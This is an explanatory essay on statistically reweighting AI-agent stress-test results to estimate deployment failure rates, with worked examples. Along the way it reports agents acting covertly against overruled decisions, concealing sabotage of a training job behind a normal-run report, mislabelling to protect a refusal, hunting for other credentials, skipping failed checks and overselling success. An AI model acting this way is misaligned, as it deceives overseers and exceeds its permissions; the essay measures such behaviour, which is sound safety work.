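# Reweighting stress-test results for AI agents to deployment frequencies

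## Why a stress-test failure rate is not a deployment rate

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or an email account, that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Its developer wants to know how often it will do something harmful in use, such as deleting records it should have kept or hiding a change from the person it works for. Most such actions are rare in ordinary work, so developers test agents in artificial situations that make such actions likely and report how often the agent failed. The resulting failure rate is accurate only for the test's mix of situations, which no real group of users will produce. Reweighting is a statistical procedure that estimates the rate in real use by counting each test result in proportion to how common its situation is in deployment relative to the test. Survey statisticians and engineers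 who simulate rare accidents have used the same correction for decades.

### Episodes, scenarios and judges

The unit of counting is the episode, which is one run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the last action. The target deployment is the population of real episodes, for a particular product, group of users and period, whose failure rate someone wants to know.

A stress-test scenario is a test situation written or selected because it is likely to provoke a harmful action. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 such scenarios, generated by a language model. In each, the agent has a task and two tools meant to complete it. The safe tool returns an error on every valid call, while the harmful one works but comes with an explicit warning against using it. The testers then add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The propensity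 score, an aggregate measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool, reached 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when the same tool, with the same warning, had an innocuous one. These two scores describe o4-mini's behavior in different setups, and neither is its rate independent of setup.

A judge also has to decide whether an episode contains the harmful action. The judge is usually another language model that reads the transcript and assigns it to a category under written instructions.

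### Nineteen runs out of twenty

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes a careful stress test in which the agent works as a research assistant at an AI company. The team has a training job in the queue that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Petri, a tool in which an auditing model conducts the simulated interaction, ran this one fixed scenario 20 times against each of 12 models, and a GPT-5.5 judge sorted the 240 transcripts.

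Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 of its 20 runs. It told the team in eight of those and concealed what it had done in the other 11. In one of the concealed cases, it replaced the data the job depended on with zeros and then reported a normal run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to intervene covertly, and it did so once.

The error bars on these figures are Wilson 95% intervals, a standard way of putting a range around a proportion from a small sample. For 19 out of 20, the interval is roughly 76% to 99%. Lynch and colleagues explain that this range covers how much the rate might move if they drew another 20 runs of the same scenario. It does not cover mistakes by the judge, which need not be random. In a separate experiment in the same study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the prompt indicated that the right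 label would be used to train away a refusal. The interval also does not cover a change of scenario. When the team ran a different story, about a founder hiding a payment to himself, Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered with the records in 6 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4, which had intervened in 8 of 20 runs at the fictional laboratory, tampered in all 20. The harmful action differs between the two stories, so an interval for the rate in one does not give a range for the rate in the other. Nor does the interval measure how often a real agent is overruled on model welfare while it has write access to the training pipeline.

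The team says it was searching for interesting failures and repeatedly revised the scenario against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% therefore partly reflects how well the search went. The team warns that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that triggers the behavior in that model. It also says that twenty runs can establish that a behavior recurs in a model but cannot rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the situation might be a test, so the model might act differently outside one.

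Averaging over more scenarios does not fix this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, reports how often agents cheat as a mean over 25 scenarios, and gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This is in effect a raw rate, the number of failures divided by the number of test episodes, with no weighting. If Gray Swan replaced five mild scenarios with five harsh ones, the figure would rise even if no agent changed. The rate is still a reasonable way to compare models on a fixed set of tasks.

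### The cost of waiting for a rare event

When failures are fairly common, we can count them in ordinary episodes, without stress-test scenarios or reweighting. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied judges to 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents and found, in the public part of the data, severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review in 1.9% of sessions, or about one in fifty.

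The rarer a failure is, the more episodes it takes to observe. If a failure has rate $r$ per episode, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-r)^n$, which is approximately $e^{-rn}$ for small $r$. This falls to 5% when $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so it takes about $3/r$ episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a practical example with 100,000 sampled conversations, where an event must have a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Conversely, seeing no failures in $n$ episodes rules out only rates above about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.

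OpenAI has taken plain sampling about as far as anyone. Its method, deployment simulation, takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later observed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) limits the method to behaviors that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, chance of producing the failure at least once. A 95% chance would take 30 million conversations.

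Even that many conversations would yield only about one event, which is too few to estimate a rate well. The relative error of a count of $k$ rare events is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so estimating the rate to within about 10% takes a hundred events, which would require a billion conversations.

Agents make all this harder. Williams and colleagues point out that a typical agent episode can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each call depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems might cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools. Its agent study used about 120,000 coding episodes. By the $3/r$ rule, a failure rarer than one in 40,000 would have less than a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

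Failures this rare still matter in large deployments. A product that runs a million episodes a day would have a one-in-10-million failure about every ten days. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which more than a billion users run agents continuously and even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur many times.

### The identity behind reweighting

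Sort every episode in the target deployment into situations that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Write $p(s)$ for the natural frequency of situation $s$, meaning the share of deployment episodes in which it occurs, and $f(s)$ for the conditional failure rate, meaning how often the agent takes the harmful action given that situation. Then

$$\text{deployment rate} = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s).$$

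This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any way of sorting. A stress test draws its situations with different probabilities, $q(s)$, which make up the test distribution. Its raw rate therefore settles, with enough episodes, at

$$\text{raw rate} = \sum_s q(s)\, f(s).$$

If the agent behaves the same way in a given situation whether or not it is in a test, both sums contain the same $f(s)$, and only the multipliers differ. To turn the lower sum into the upper one, multiply each term by

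$$w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

and the $q(s)$ cancels. That ratio is the weight, which statisticians also know as the likelihood ratio. In practice the evaluator goes through the test episodes, scores each one 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplies by the weight of its situation, and takes the average. The result is the reweighted rate.

Some real figures help here. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which the researchers planted cues in an agent's working environment and recorded whether the text ever reached the agent. For the type of cue labeled "authority", it did so in 74.2% of 32,989 runs. The failure in question, such as paying the wrong party, occurred in 47.6% of the runs where the agent read the cue and in 7.1% of those where it did not. The raw rate is

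$$0.742 \times 0.476 + 0.258 \times 0.071 \approx 0.372,$$

or 37%. Now suppose that in some deployment an agent reads a cue of this kind in one episode out of 1,000. (This frequency is invented; the others are not.) The weights are

| Situation | Share of test, $q$ | Share of deployment, $p$ | Weight, $p/q$ | Failure rate, $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the cue | 0.742 | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.476 |
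| Agent does not read it | 0.258 | 0.999 | 3.87 | 0.071 |

and the reweighted rate is $0.001 \times 0.476 + 0.999 \times 0.071$, or about 7.1%. The raw rate was too high by a factor of five. Almost all of the corrected figure comes from the quarter of the runs in which the trap never sprang, which most readers of a stress test would skip. The example is only arithmetic, though. The data pool many models, and a run with an unread trap in it is not quite an ordinary working day, so 7.1% is not a forecast for any product.

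Reweighting stress-test results can measure rare failures with far fewer episodes than plain sampling. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one deployment episode out of 100,000, and the agent fails in 20% of those episodes and never fails elsewhere. The deployment failure rate is 2 per million, so plain sampling would need 1.5 million episodes for a 95% chance of observing at least one failure. A stress test of 1,000 episodes, half of them in the dangerous situation, would produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so the estimated deployment rate is $100 \times 0.00002 / 1{,}000$, or 2 per million, with a standard error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 60 million episodes for the same precision.

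The estimate assumes that the agent never fails anywhere else. The other 500 test episodes had no failures, but by the $3/n$ rule this excludes only failure rates above 0.6%, which is 3,000 times the estimate. Reweighting lets an evaluator measure failures with few episodes, but only in situations somebody thought to test. To rule out frequent failures elsewhere, the evaluator needs either a great many ordinary episodes or a good argument that ordinary episodes are safe.

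In this identity, the 19 out of 20 is an estimate of $f(s)$ for a single situation. If one real episode in a million resembles that scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior there adds about 0.95 failures per million episodes to the deployment rate. If one in 10,000 does, it adds about 95. The study was not designed to measure how often such episodes occur, and it contains no evidence favoring either frequency.

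### Where the method stands for language models

Williams and colleagues propose roughly this procedure as future work. They suggest that later versions of deployment simulation could use stratified sampling, which would divide the conversations into classes (strata), draw more heavily from those where misalignment is likely, and then correct for the bias. They add that the correction would not help with failures that arise from a new product capability and that old conversations do not elicit.

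The research they cite for this step concerns language models more generally, and much of it weights the model's outputs rather than its inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model's answers to a fixed query will be harmful. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight them back to the original. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from just 500 answers. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a related technique and report the 30-fold reduction for a small open model, Qwen 3 4B. These methods improve estimates of $f(s)$ for a given $s$, but not of $p(s)$. Wu and Hilton's 2025 work, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language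 Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits with formalizing rare-event estimation for language models, is closer to reweighting stress tests because it applies importance sampling to the inputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as at an early stage, with direct sampling as the norm.

For agents, *agent-risk* (2026) comes closest. It divides episodes into strata, gives each stratum a probability and a harm rate, and adds up the products to check whether a change to an agent keeps total harm under a set limit. It also allows for a bounded gap between the harm rates in re-run and live episodes.

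As of early December 2026, no developer or institute appears to have published a deployment failure rate for an agent based on reweighted stress tests. OpenAI has many of the parts needed to do this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), dated December 3, lists deployment simulation and adversarial auditing under separate headings. A tool called LASER, which OpenAI describes as a way to pick out high-value data for safety evaluation, could presumably supply a skewed sample. Outsiders can do the arithmetic on any published test, but they need natural frequencies from records of real use, which mostly only the developers hold.

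## Choosing the target deployment and measuring natural frequencies

Natural frequencies depend on the target deployment, so an evaluator has to specify it before counting anything. The specification includes the product, the users, the period, the agent's permissions and what counts as one case, since the same traffic gives very different percentages when counted by message than when counted by user.

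### Naming the target

The ChatGPT forecasts by Williams and colleagues have a narrow, explicit target: conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues write that their rates best represent this filtered set of conversations. The rates should therefore not be used for Enterprise customers, who presumably attach files often.

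Permissions matter at least as much for agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. On August 14, 2026, auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks each action, became the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If an agent attempted commands like these equally often under both settings, about eight times as many would run under manual approval as under auto mode. Another 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An estimate for "Claude Code, July to September 2026" would average over these settings and would not describe any one of them.

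The evaluator also has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) counts an attempted forbidden action as a violation even when a gate stops it. That is a reasonable way to measure an agent's dispositions but a poor way to forecast how many databases it will delete. Either definition of failure works as long as the stress test and the target deployment use the same one.

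The definition of the target deployment should include dates because traffic changes over time. For the median category of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models.

Qi and colleagues point out that giving severe situations extra weight at this stage turns an estimate of average behavior in deployment into a risk assessment, which is useful but is not a rate. Evaluators can account for severity afterwards by weighting each kind of failure by how harmful it is.

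### Per message, per call, per episode, per user

Measured frequencies can differ greatly depending on whether the unit is users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The user figure is seven times the message figure for the same traffic because a single message is enough to count a user who may have sent hundreds. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, a factor of five, so there is no fixed conversion between the two units even within one product.

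For agents the gap can be much wider. If each tool call fails independently with probability $r$, an episode of $m$ calls contains at least one failure with probability $1-(1-r)^m$. With $r$ at one in 100,000 and 200 calls per episode, about 0.2% of episodes contain a failure. But failures probably cluster. If an episode with any failures typically has ten, the same rate per call means that only about 0.02% of episodes contain a failure. The rate per call is therefore not enough to determine the share of episodes with a failure.

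Sampling in one unit and estimating in another also distorts natural frequencies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew 998,481 random tool calls from its public API and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. As Anthropic notes, sampling by call over-represents long workflows. Suppose 90% of episodes make 5 calls and 10% make 200. The long episodes then account for 82% of all calls. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each sampled call by one over the number of calls in its episode. Anthropic can do this for Claude Code, where it sees whole sessions, but not for the API, where it has no reliable way to link requests into sessions.

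A stress-test scenario is normally one episode long and yields one verdict, so the matching frequency is a share of episodes. The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it should not be combined with per-episode failure rates in the identity $\sum_s p(s) f(s)$.

### Features that define a situation

The $s$ in that identity is a class of episodes, defined by features the evaluator chooses. These features should predict failure, and a labeller should be able to recognize them in both deployment logs and test transcripts.

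Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehavior suggests some candidate features. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted remote branches when asked to "clean up old branches", an agent that looked for other credentials after an authentication error, and an agent that, after its deployment failed a check, retried with a flag that skips the check. The corresponding features would be an instruction with unclear scope, an access error with other credentials within reach, and a failed check with an override available. All three appear in a transcript before the agent does anything wrong.

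That timing is important. "The agent searched for credentials" would predict failure very well, but it is already half of the failure. The size of such a class would change with every new model, and a frequency measured on the old model's logs would not carry over. (Even "the agent ran into an access error" depends somewhat on the route the agent took, so the problem never quite goes away.)

Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on which features predict failure. They ran 13 agents through 100 synthetic scenarios. Ten of the 13 failed more than half of the scenarios about permission boundaries, such as a request to forward confidential material to a supposed outside auditor, but none failed more than 12% of those about ordinary reliability. A feature that separates these kinds of scenario is worth a lot of labelling effort, because reweighting changes the raw failure rate only if the rate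 differs between classes. If the evaluator omits a feature that matters, each class keeps the test's own mix of easy and hard cases, which biases the result.

Tests and real activity can be sorted into the same categories. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to sort tasks from 43 agent benchmarks into a US government taxonomy of occupations and work activities. In a check on 90 tasks, agreement between the model and two human annotators was about 90%. The benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, and only 1.4% of the tasks involved management.

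Reweighting a safety test to those employment shares would be a mistake. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, so weights based on employment would describe a hypothetical agent whose work is spread across occupations in the same proportions as human jobs. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether occupation predicts harmful actions. I suspect that a failed check with an override available predicts them better than industry does.

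### Labelled samples and classifiers

The most direct way to measure a situation's natural frequency is to label a random sample of episodes from the target deployment. Suppose reviewers label 20,000 episodes and find the situation in 20. The estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.15%. Since each situation contributes $p(s)f(s)$ to the deployment rate, this 2.5-fold uncertainty carries over to the contribution, and running more stress tests doesn't reduce it. The relative standard error of a rare count $k$ is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so reducing it to 10% would take about 100 occurrences, or about 100,000 labelled episodes.

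Anthropic's API sample contains around 8,000 irreversible actions, so sampling error is negligible. Labelling error is a bigger problem, because Claude assigned the labels and sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The reported 73% of calls with a human in the loop is therefore an upper bound. Several of the riskiest groups of calls also looked like security evaluations, and logs that contain other people's stress tests will overstate how often dangerous situations arise in ordinary work.

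Running a classifier over all traffic removes the sampling error and leaves the classifier's mistakes. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of other episodes it correctly leaves alone. If the true share is $p$, the flagged share $a$ is

$$a = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{a + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges.

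If a classifier flags 0.5% of episodes, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.996, the true share of real cases is $0.001/0.896$, or about 0.11%. In a million episodes, it would flag 5,000, of which about 1,000 are real and 4,000 false, and miss about 110 real cases. Using the flagged share directly would overstate the frequency by a factor of 4.5.

The corrected figure is very sensitive to the specificity. It doubles to 0.22% at 0.997 and falls to zero at 0.995. A specificity of 0.996 is realistic, because Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its auto mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls, or about 40 false alarms. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, so even a validation set of 10,000 could not distinguish a true share of 0.11% from zero. Drawing on experience at Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Measuring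 the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

Errors in the sensitivity estimate matter less as long as sensitivity is high, but evaluators tend to know sensitivity less well. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions, a figure based on only 52 cases, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic ones. Validating it on synthetic cases alone would have put the miss rate at about a third of the rate on real ones. The 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

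The correction fails when the classifier is very insensitive. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for customer-transaction agents caught about a fifth of known defect patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but a flagged share of zero from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that, in general, the correction becomes unstable when $Se + Sp - 1$ is small.

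Sensitivity and specificity also have to be in the same unit as the frequency. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per tool call and independent errors, a classifier would flag a third of all clean episodes that contain 100 classified calls. The validation cases should be sampled at random from the deployment, as Dobi and colleagues recommend, because a convenient set of clear examples will make the classifier look better than it is.

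### Reviewing what the screen did not flag

Two-phase sampling gets around much of this. A cheap screen sorts all $N$ episodes into $N_1$ flagged and $N_0$ unflagged ones. Reviewers then look closely at a random sample from each group. If they find real cases in a share $h_1$ of the flagged sample and $h_0$ of the unflagged sample, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{N_1}{N}h_1 + \frac{N_0}{N}h_0.$$

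The screen's error rates do not appear in the formula, because the reviewers measure their effects directly.

Suppose a screen flags 20,000 of a million episodes. Reviewers find 40 real cases among 1,000 flagged episodes and one among 5,000 unflagged ones. That implies 800 cases in the flagged group and 196 in the unflagged group, for a total frequency of about 0.1%. The one case found among the unflagged episodes accounts for a fifth of this estimate, and the 95% interval for the unflagged group runs from about 5 cases to about 1,100. Extra reviewing effort should usually go to the unflagged group, because most of the uncertainty is there.

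In 2026 Anthropic ran a screen without this last step to find incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and escalated 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for review. The screen found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

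The design suits Anthropic's purpose, which was to find incidents. But four incidents in 481 million transcripts does not give a rate, because $h_0$ is unknown: Anthropic describes no sampling of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage passed over. The search may have missed incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set with internet access, which turned out to contain the fourth incident. The transcripts also came largely from red-teaming, evaluations and training environments, so even a perfect count would not be a natural frequency for any product.

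Even if reviewers had sampled 10,000 unflagged transcripts and found no cases, the $3/n$ rule would still allow up to about 140,000 missed cases. For situations this rare, planting known cases in the traffic and measuring how many the screen catches is probably better, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

The same gap affects rates among flagged sessions. Anthropic regraded Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Each rate is an $h_1$ and does not give the share of all sessions with such harm.

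Pinterest's system uses a risk score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Dobi and colleagues sample each item with a probability that rises with its views and its score, then divide by that probability when computing the estimate. They add a small constant to the score so that every item can be sampled, including those scored as harmless. In production, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. When they severely degraded the score in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the confidence interval widened by 63%. A poor screen therefore makes this design's estimates less precise, whereas in a search that ignores unflagged items it would miss an unknown number of cases.

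### Public logs, expert judgement and invented prompts

Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's logs. One public alternative is WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, so they may differ from paying customers. Williams and colleagues still found WildChat informative about chat misbehavior, though less so than recent traffic, and they caution that agents would need separate validation. The public SWE-chat sessions are a closer match for coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used them to measure failures such as severe overselling of success, which occurred in 1.8% of sessions, and an evaluator could also label the situations in those sessions.

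When a product has no logs, or a situation is too rare to appear in them, the evaluator has to rely on expert judgement to estimate the situation's frequency. Incident reports can inform the estimate, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and don't give the total number of episodes. Splitting the situation into parts that can be measured helps. If 2% of episodes give the agent write access to production systems and 1% include a failed safety check, both would occur in 0.02% of episodes if they were independent. They probably aren't, since checks tend to guard production systems, so the expert has to estimate how far the true frequency is from 0.02%. The expert should give a range, and the evaluator should report the deployment rate at both ends of it.

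An evaluator can also invent a distribution of prompts, and the resulting probabilities can be very precise. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RareTrap, which estimates how often a model will produce extremely long or repetitive answers. To create a prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution, uses a fixed mapping to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model, and decodes those tokens into text. To reach rare behavior, it keeps the tenth of the prompts with the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme as the cutoff, and repeats. Multiplying the successive shares gives the probability. In the four setups where Eshra and colleagues compared this method with plain sampling, the average estimates agreed. For Claude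 Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was about one in 3,000.

That estimate is sound, but the quantity it measures depends on the surrogate. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of such an answer was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when a small Qwen model did. Eshra and colleagues explain this dependence and say that readers should treat the results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence." The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary requests. Converting the one in 3,000 into a deployment rate would require knowing the probability that a real user sends each of these prompts, which is practically zero for most strings of 40 near-random tokens.

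## Stratified reweighting: sampling by class of situation

Once an evaluator has a short list of situations and a measured frequency for each, the identity $\sum_s p(s) f(s)$ can serve as a plan for the test itself. Survey statisticians call this plan stratified sampling, and the classes of situation strata. The steps are:

1. Define the strata so that every episode in the target deployment falls into exactly one.
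2. Fix the natural frequency of each stratum from deployment records. Survey texts write it $W_h$ for stratum $h$, and the $W_h$ add up to 1.
3. Choose the number of test episodes $n_h$ for each stratum before seeing any results.
4. Run the episodes and count the failures $x_h$ in each stratum. The estimated conditional failure rate is $\hat f_h = x_h/n_h$.
5. Multiply and add:

$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h \hat f_h.$$

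Test episodes do not have to be divided among strata in the same proportions as in deployment. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any split that gives every stratum at least one episode, as long as selection within each stratum is random. The feature used to sort episodes into strata can also be crude. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) sorted models' exam answers by the models' stated confidence, which was badly miscalibrated. In simulations, checking a random sample from each confidence band still recovered GPT-5.5's accuracy of 80.5% with almost no bias.

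Random selection within a stratum is harder in a stress test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies the same weighting to web pages, under the stated assumptions that the size of each cell is known and that the sampled pages in a cell represent the unsampled ones. A researcher can draw pages at random from a crawl, but somebody has to write the scenarios for a rare and dangerous stratum, and those scenarios may be more provocative than the real situations in it. The calculations below assume that the scenarios are not more provocative.

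If the episodes are independent, each $\hat f_h$ is an ordinary proportion, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{f_h(1-f_h)}{n_h}.$$

The variance formula squares the frequencies, so an error in the failure rate of a stratum that makes up 97% of the deployment adds almost a million times as much variance as an equal error in one that makes up 0.1%. Substituting the observed $\hat f_h$ for the unknown $f_h$ and taking the square root gives the plug-in standard error.

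### A coding agent that may destroy data

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding agent destroys data its user wanted to keep, and divides the agent's tasks into three strata. All numbers in this example are invented. Stratum A is ordinary work, where the task doesn't call for deleting or overwriting anything. In stratum B, the task calls for deletion and its scope is clear. In stratum C, the user asks for a cleanup of unclear scope, and the agent has write access to the only copy of something. The developer runs 1,000 episodes and, as stress testers do, puts half of them in situations where trouble is likely.

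| Stratum | Natural frequency | Test episodes | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution per 100,000 | Standard error of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.9% | 300 | 3 | 1% | 29 | 16.7 |
| C | 0.1% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.8 |

The raw rate is 103 failures in 1,000 episodes, or 10.3%. The reweighted rate is

$$0.97 \times 0 + 0.029 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.00049,$$

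or 49 per 100,000 episodes, about 210 times lower. The plug-in standard error is 17 per 100,000.

Almost all of that error comes from B, where the result rests on three failures. Stratum C took half the budget and produced 97% of the failures, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variance. Running another 10,000 episodes in C would leave the standard error at 17, whereas running another 300 in B would cut it to about 12. (The formula also treats the natural frequencies as exact. If the 0.1% came from 20 labelled cases, C's contribution would be uncertain by a further 4 or 5 per 100,000.)

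The same estimate can be written with one weight per episode, which is convenient for anyone who receives a file of results. With $n$ test episodes in all, the weight $p/q$ becomes

$$w_h = \frac{W_h}{n_h/n},$$

which is 4.85 in A, 0.097 in B and 0.002 in C. Three failures at 0.097 and 100 at 0.002 add up to 0.49, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00049 again. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In a deployment of a million episodes, each test episode in A stands for 4,850 real ones, each in B for about 97, and each in C for two.

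Pinterest uses the same kind of weight both when it samples content by risk score and when it audits a model that passes some content without human review. According to *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reviewers check a random sample of the passed items, and each checked item gets a weight of one divided by its logged probability of being audited.

### What the standard error of 17 hides

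In the table, stratum A contributes nothing to the estimate or its standard error. The zero contribution to the error is an artifact of the plug-in formula, which has $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ in the numerator and so gives zero when there are no failures, however few episodes the developer ran. Ten episodes without a failure in A would have produced the same overall standard error of 17. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an estimated error of zero does not establish that the true probability is zero.

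By the $3/n$ rule, 200 episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5% in A (1.49% exactly). Since A is 97% of the deployment, it could contribute up to 1,440 failures per 100,000 episodes, 29 times the whole estimate. An honest report of this test would include both the estimate of about 49 per 100,000, based on the failures found, and the fact that the test cannot exclude a total near 1,500.

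To bring the limit for A down to the size of the estimate, the developer needs $0.97 \times 3/n_A = 0.00049$, so $n_A$ is about 5,900 episodes, all without a failure. That is nearly six times the size of the whole stress test, all in a class where no failures are expected. A single failure in A during the original test, or one episode there that the judge wrongly marked as a failure, would have added 485 per 100,000 to the estimate.

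There are more general error bounds, but they are not much use here. Choi and colleagues give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the failure rates:

$$\Pr(|\hat r - r| \ge \epsilon) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\epsilon^2}{\sum_h W_h^2/n_h}\right).$$

For the coding agent, the 95% margin is 9.3 percentage points, or 9,300 per 100,000. The bound must hold even if half the episodes in A fail, and it doesn't use the fact that none did.

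### Allocating the episodes

If the aim is the smallest variance for a given number of episodes, there is a best allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Write $S_h = \sqrt{f_h(1-f_h)}$ for the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result in stratum $h$. The variance is then $\sum_h W_h^2 S_h^2/n_h$, and one more episode in stratum $h$ lowers it by

$$\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h} - \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h+1} = \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

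As long as this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving an episode to the first from the second improves the estimate. At the optimum the gains are equal, so $W_h S_h/n_h$ is practically the same everywhere, and

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_g W_g S_g}.$$

When an episode in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, the optimal number of episodes from that stratum is proportional to $W_h S_h/\sqrt{c_h}$ instead (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026, *TS-Neyman*).

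Neyman's formula needs a failure rate for A, which the test did not produce. Suppose the developer guesses 1 in 100,000. Then $W_h S_h$ is 0.00307 in A, 0.00289 in B and 0.00040 in C, and the best allocation gives them 48%, 45% and 6% of the episodes. The stress test gave them 20%, 30% and 50%. An episode in C is 20,000 times as likely to fail as one in A, but its standard deviation is only about 126 times as large, because $S_h$ is close to the square root of the failure rate when failures are rare. A gets more episodes than C because it is 970 times as common.

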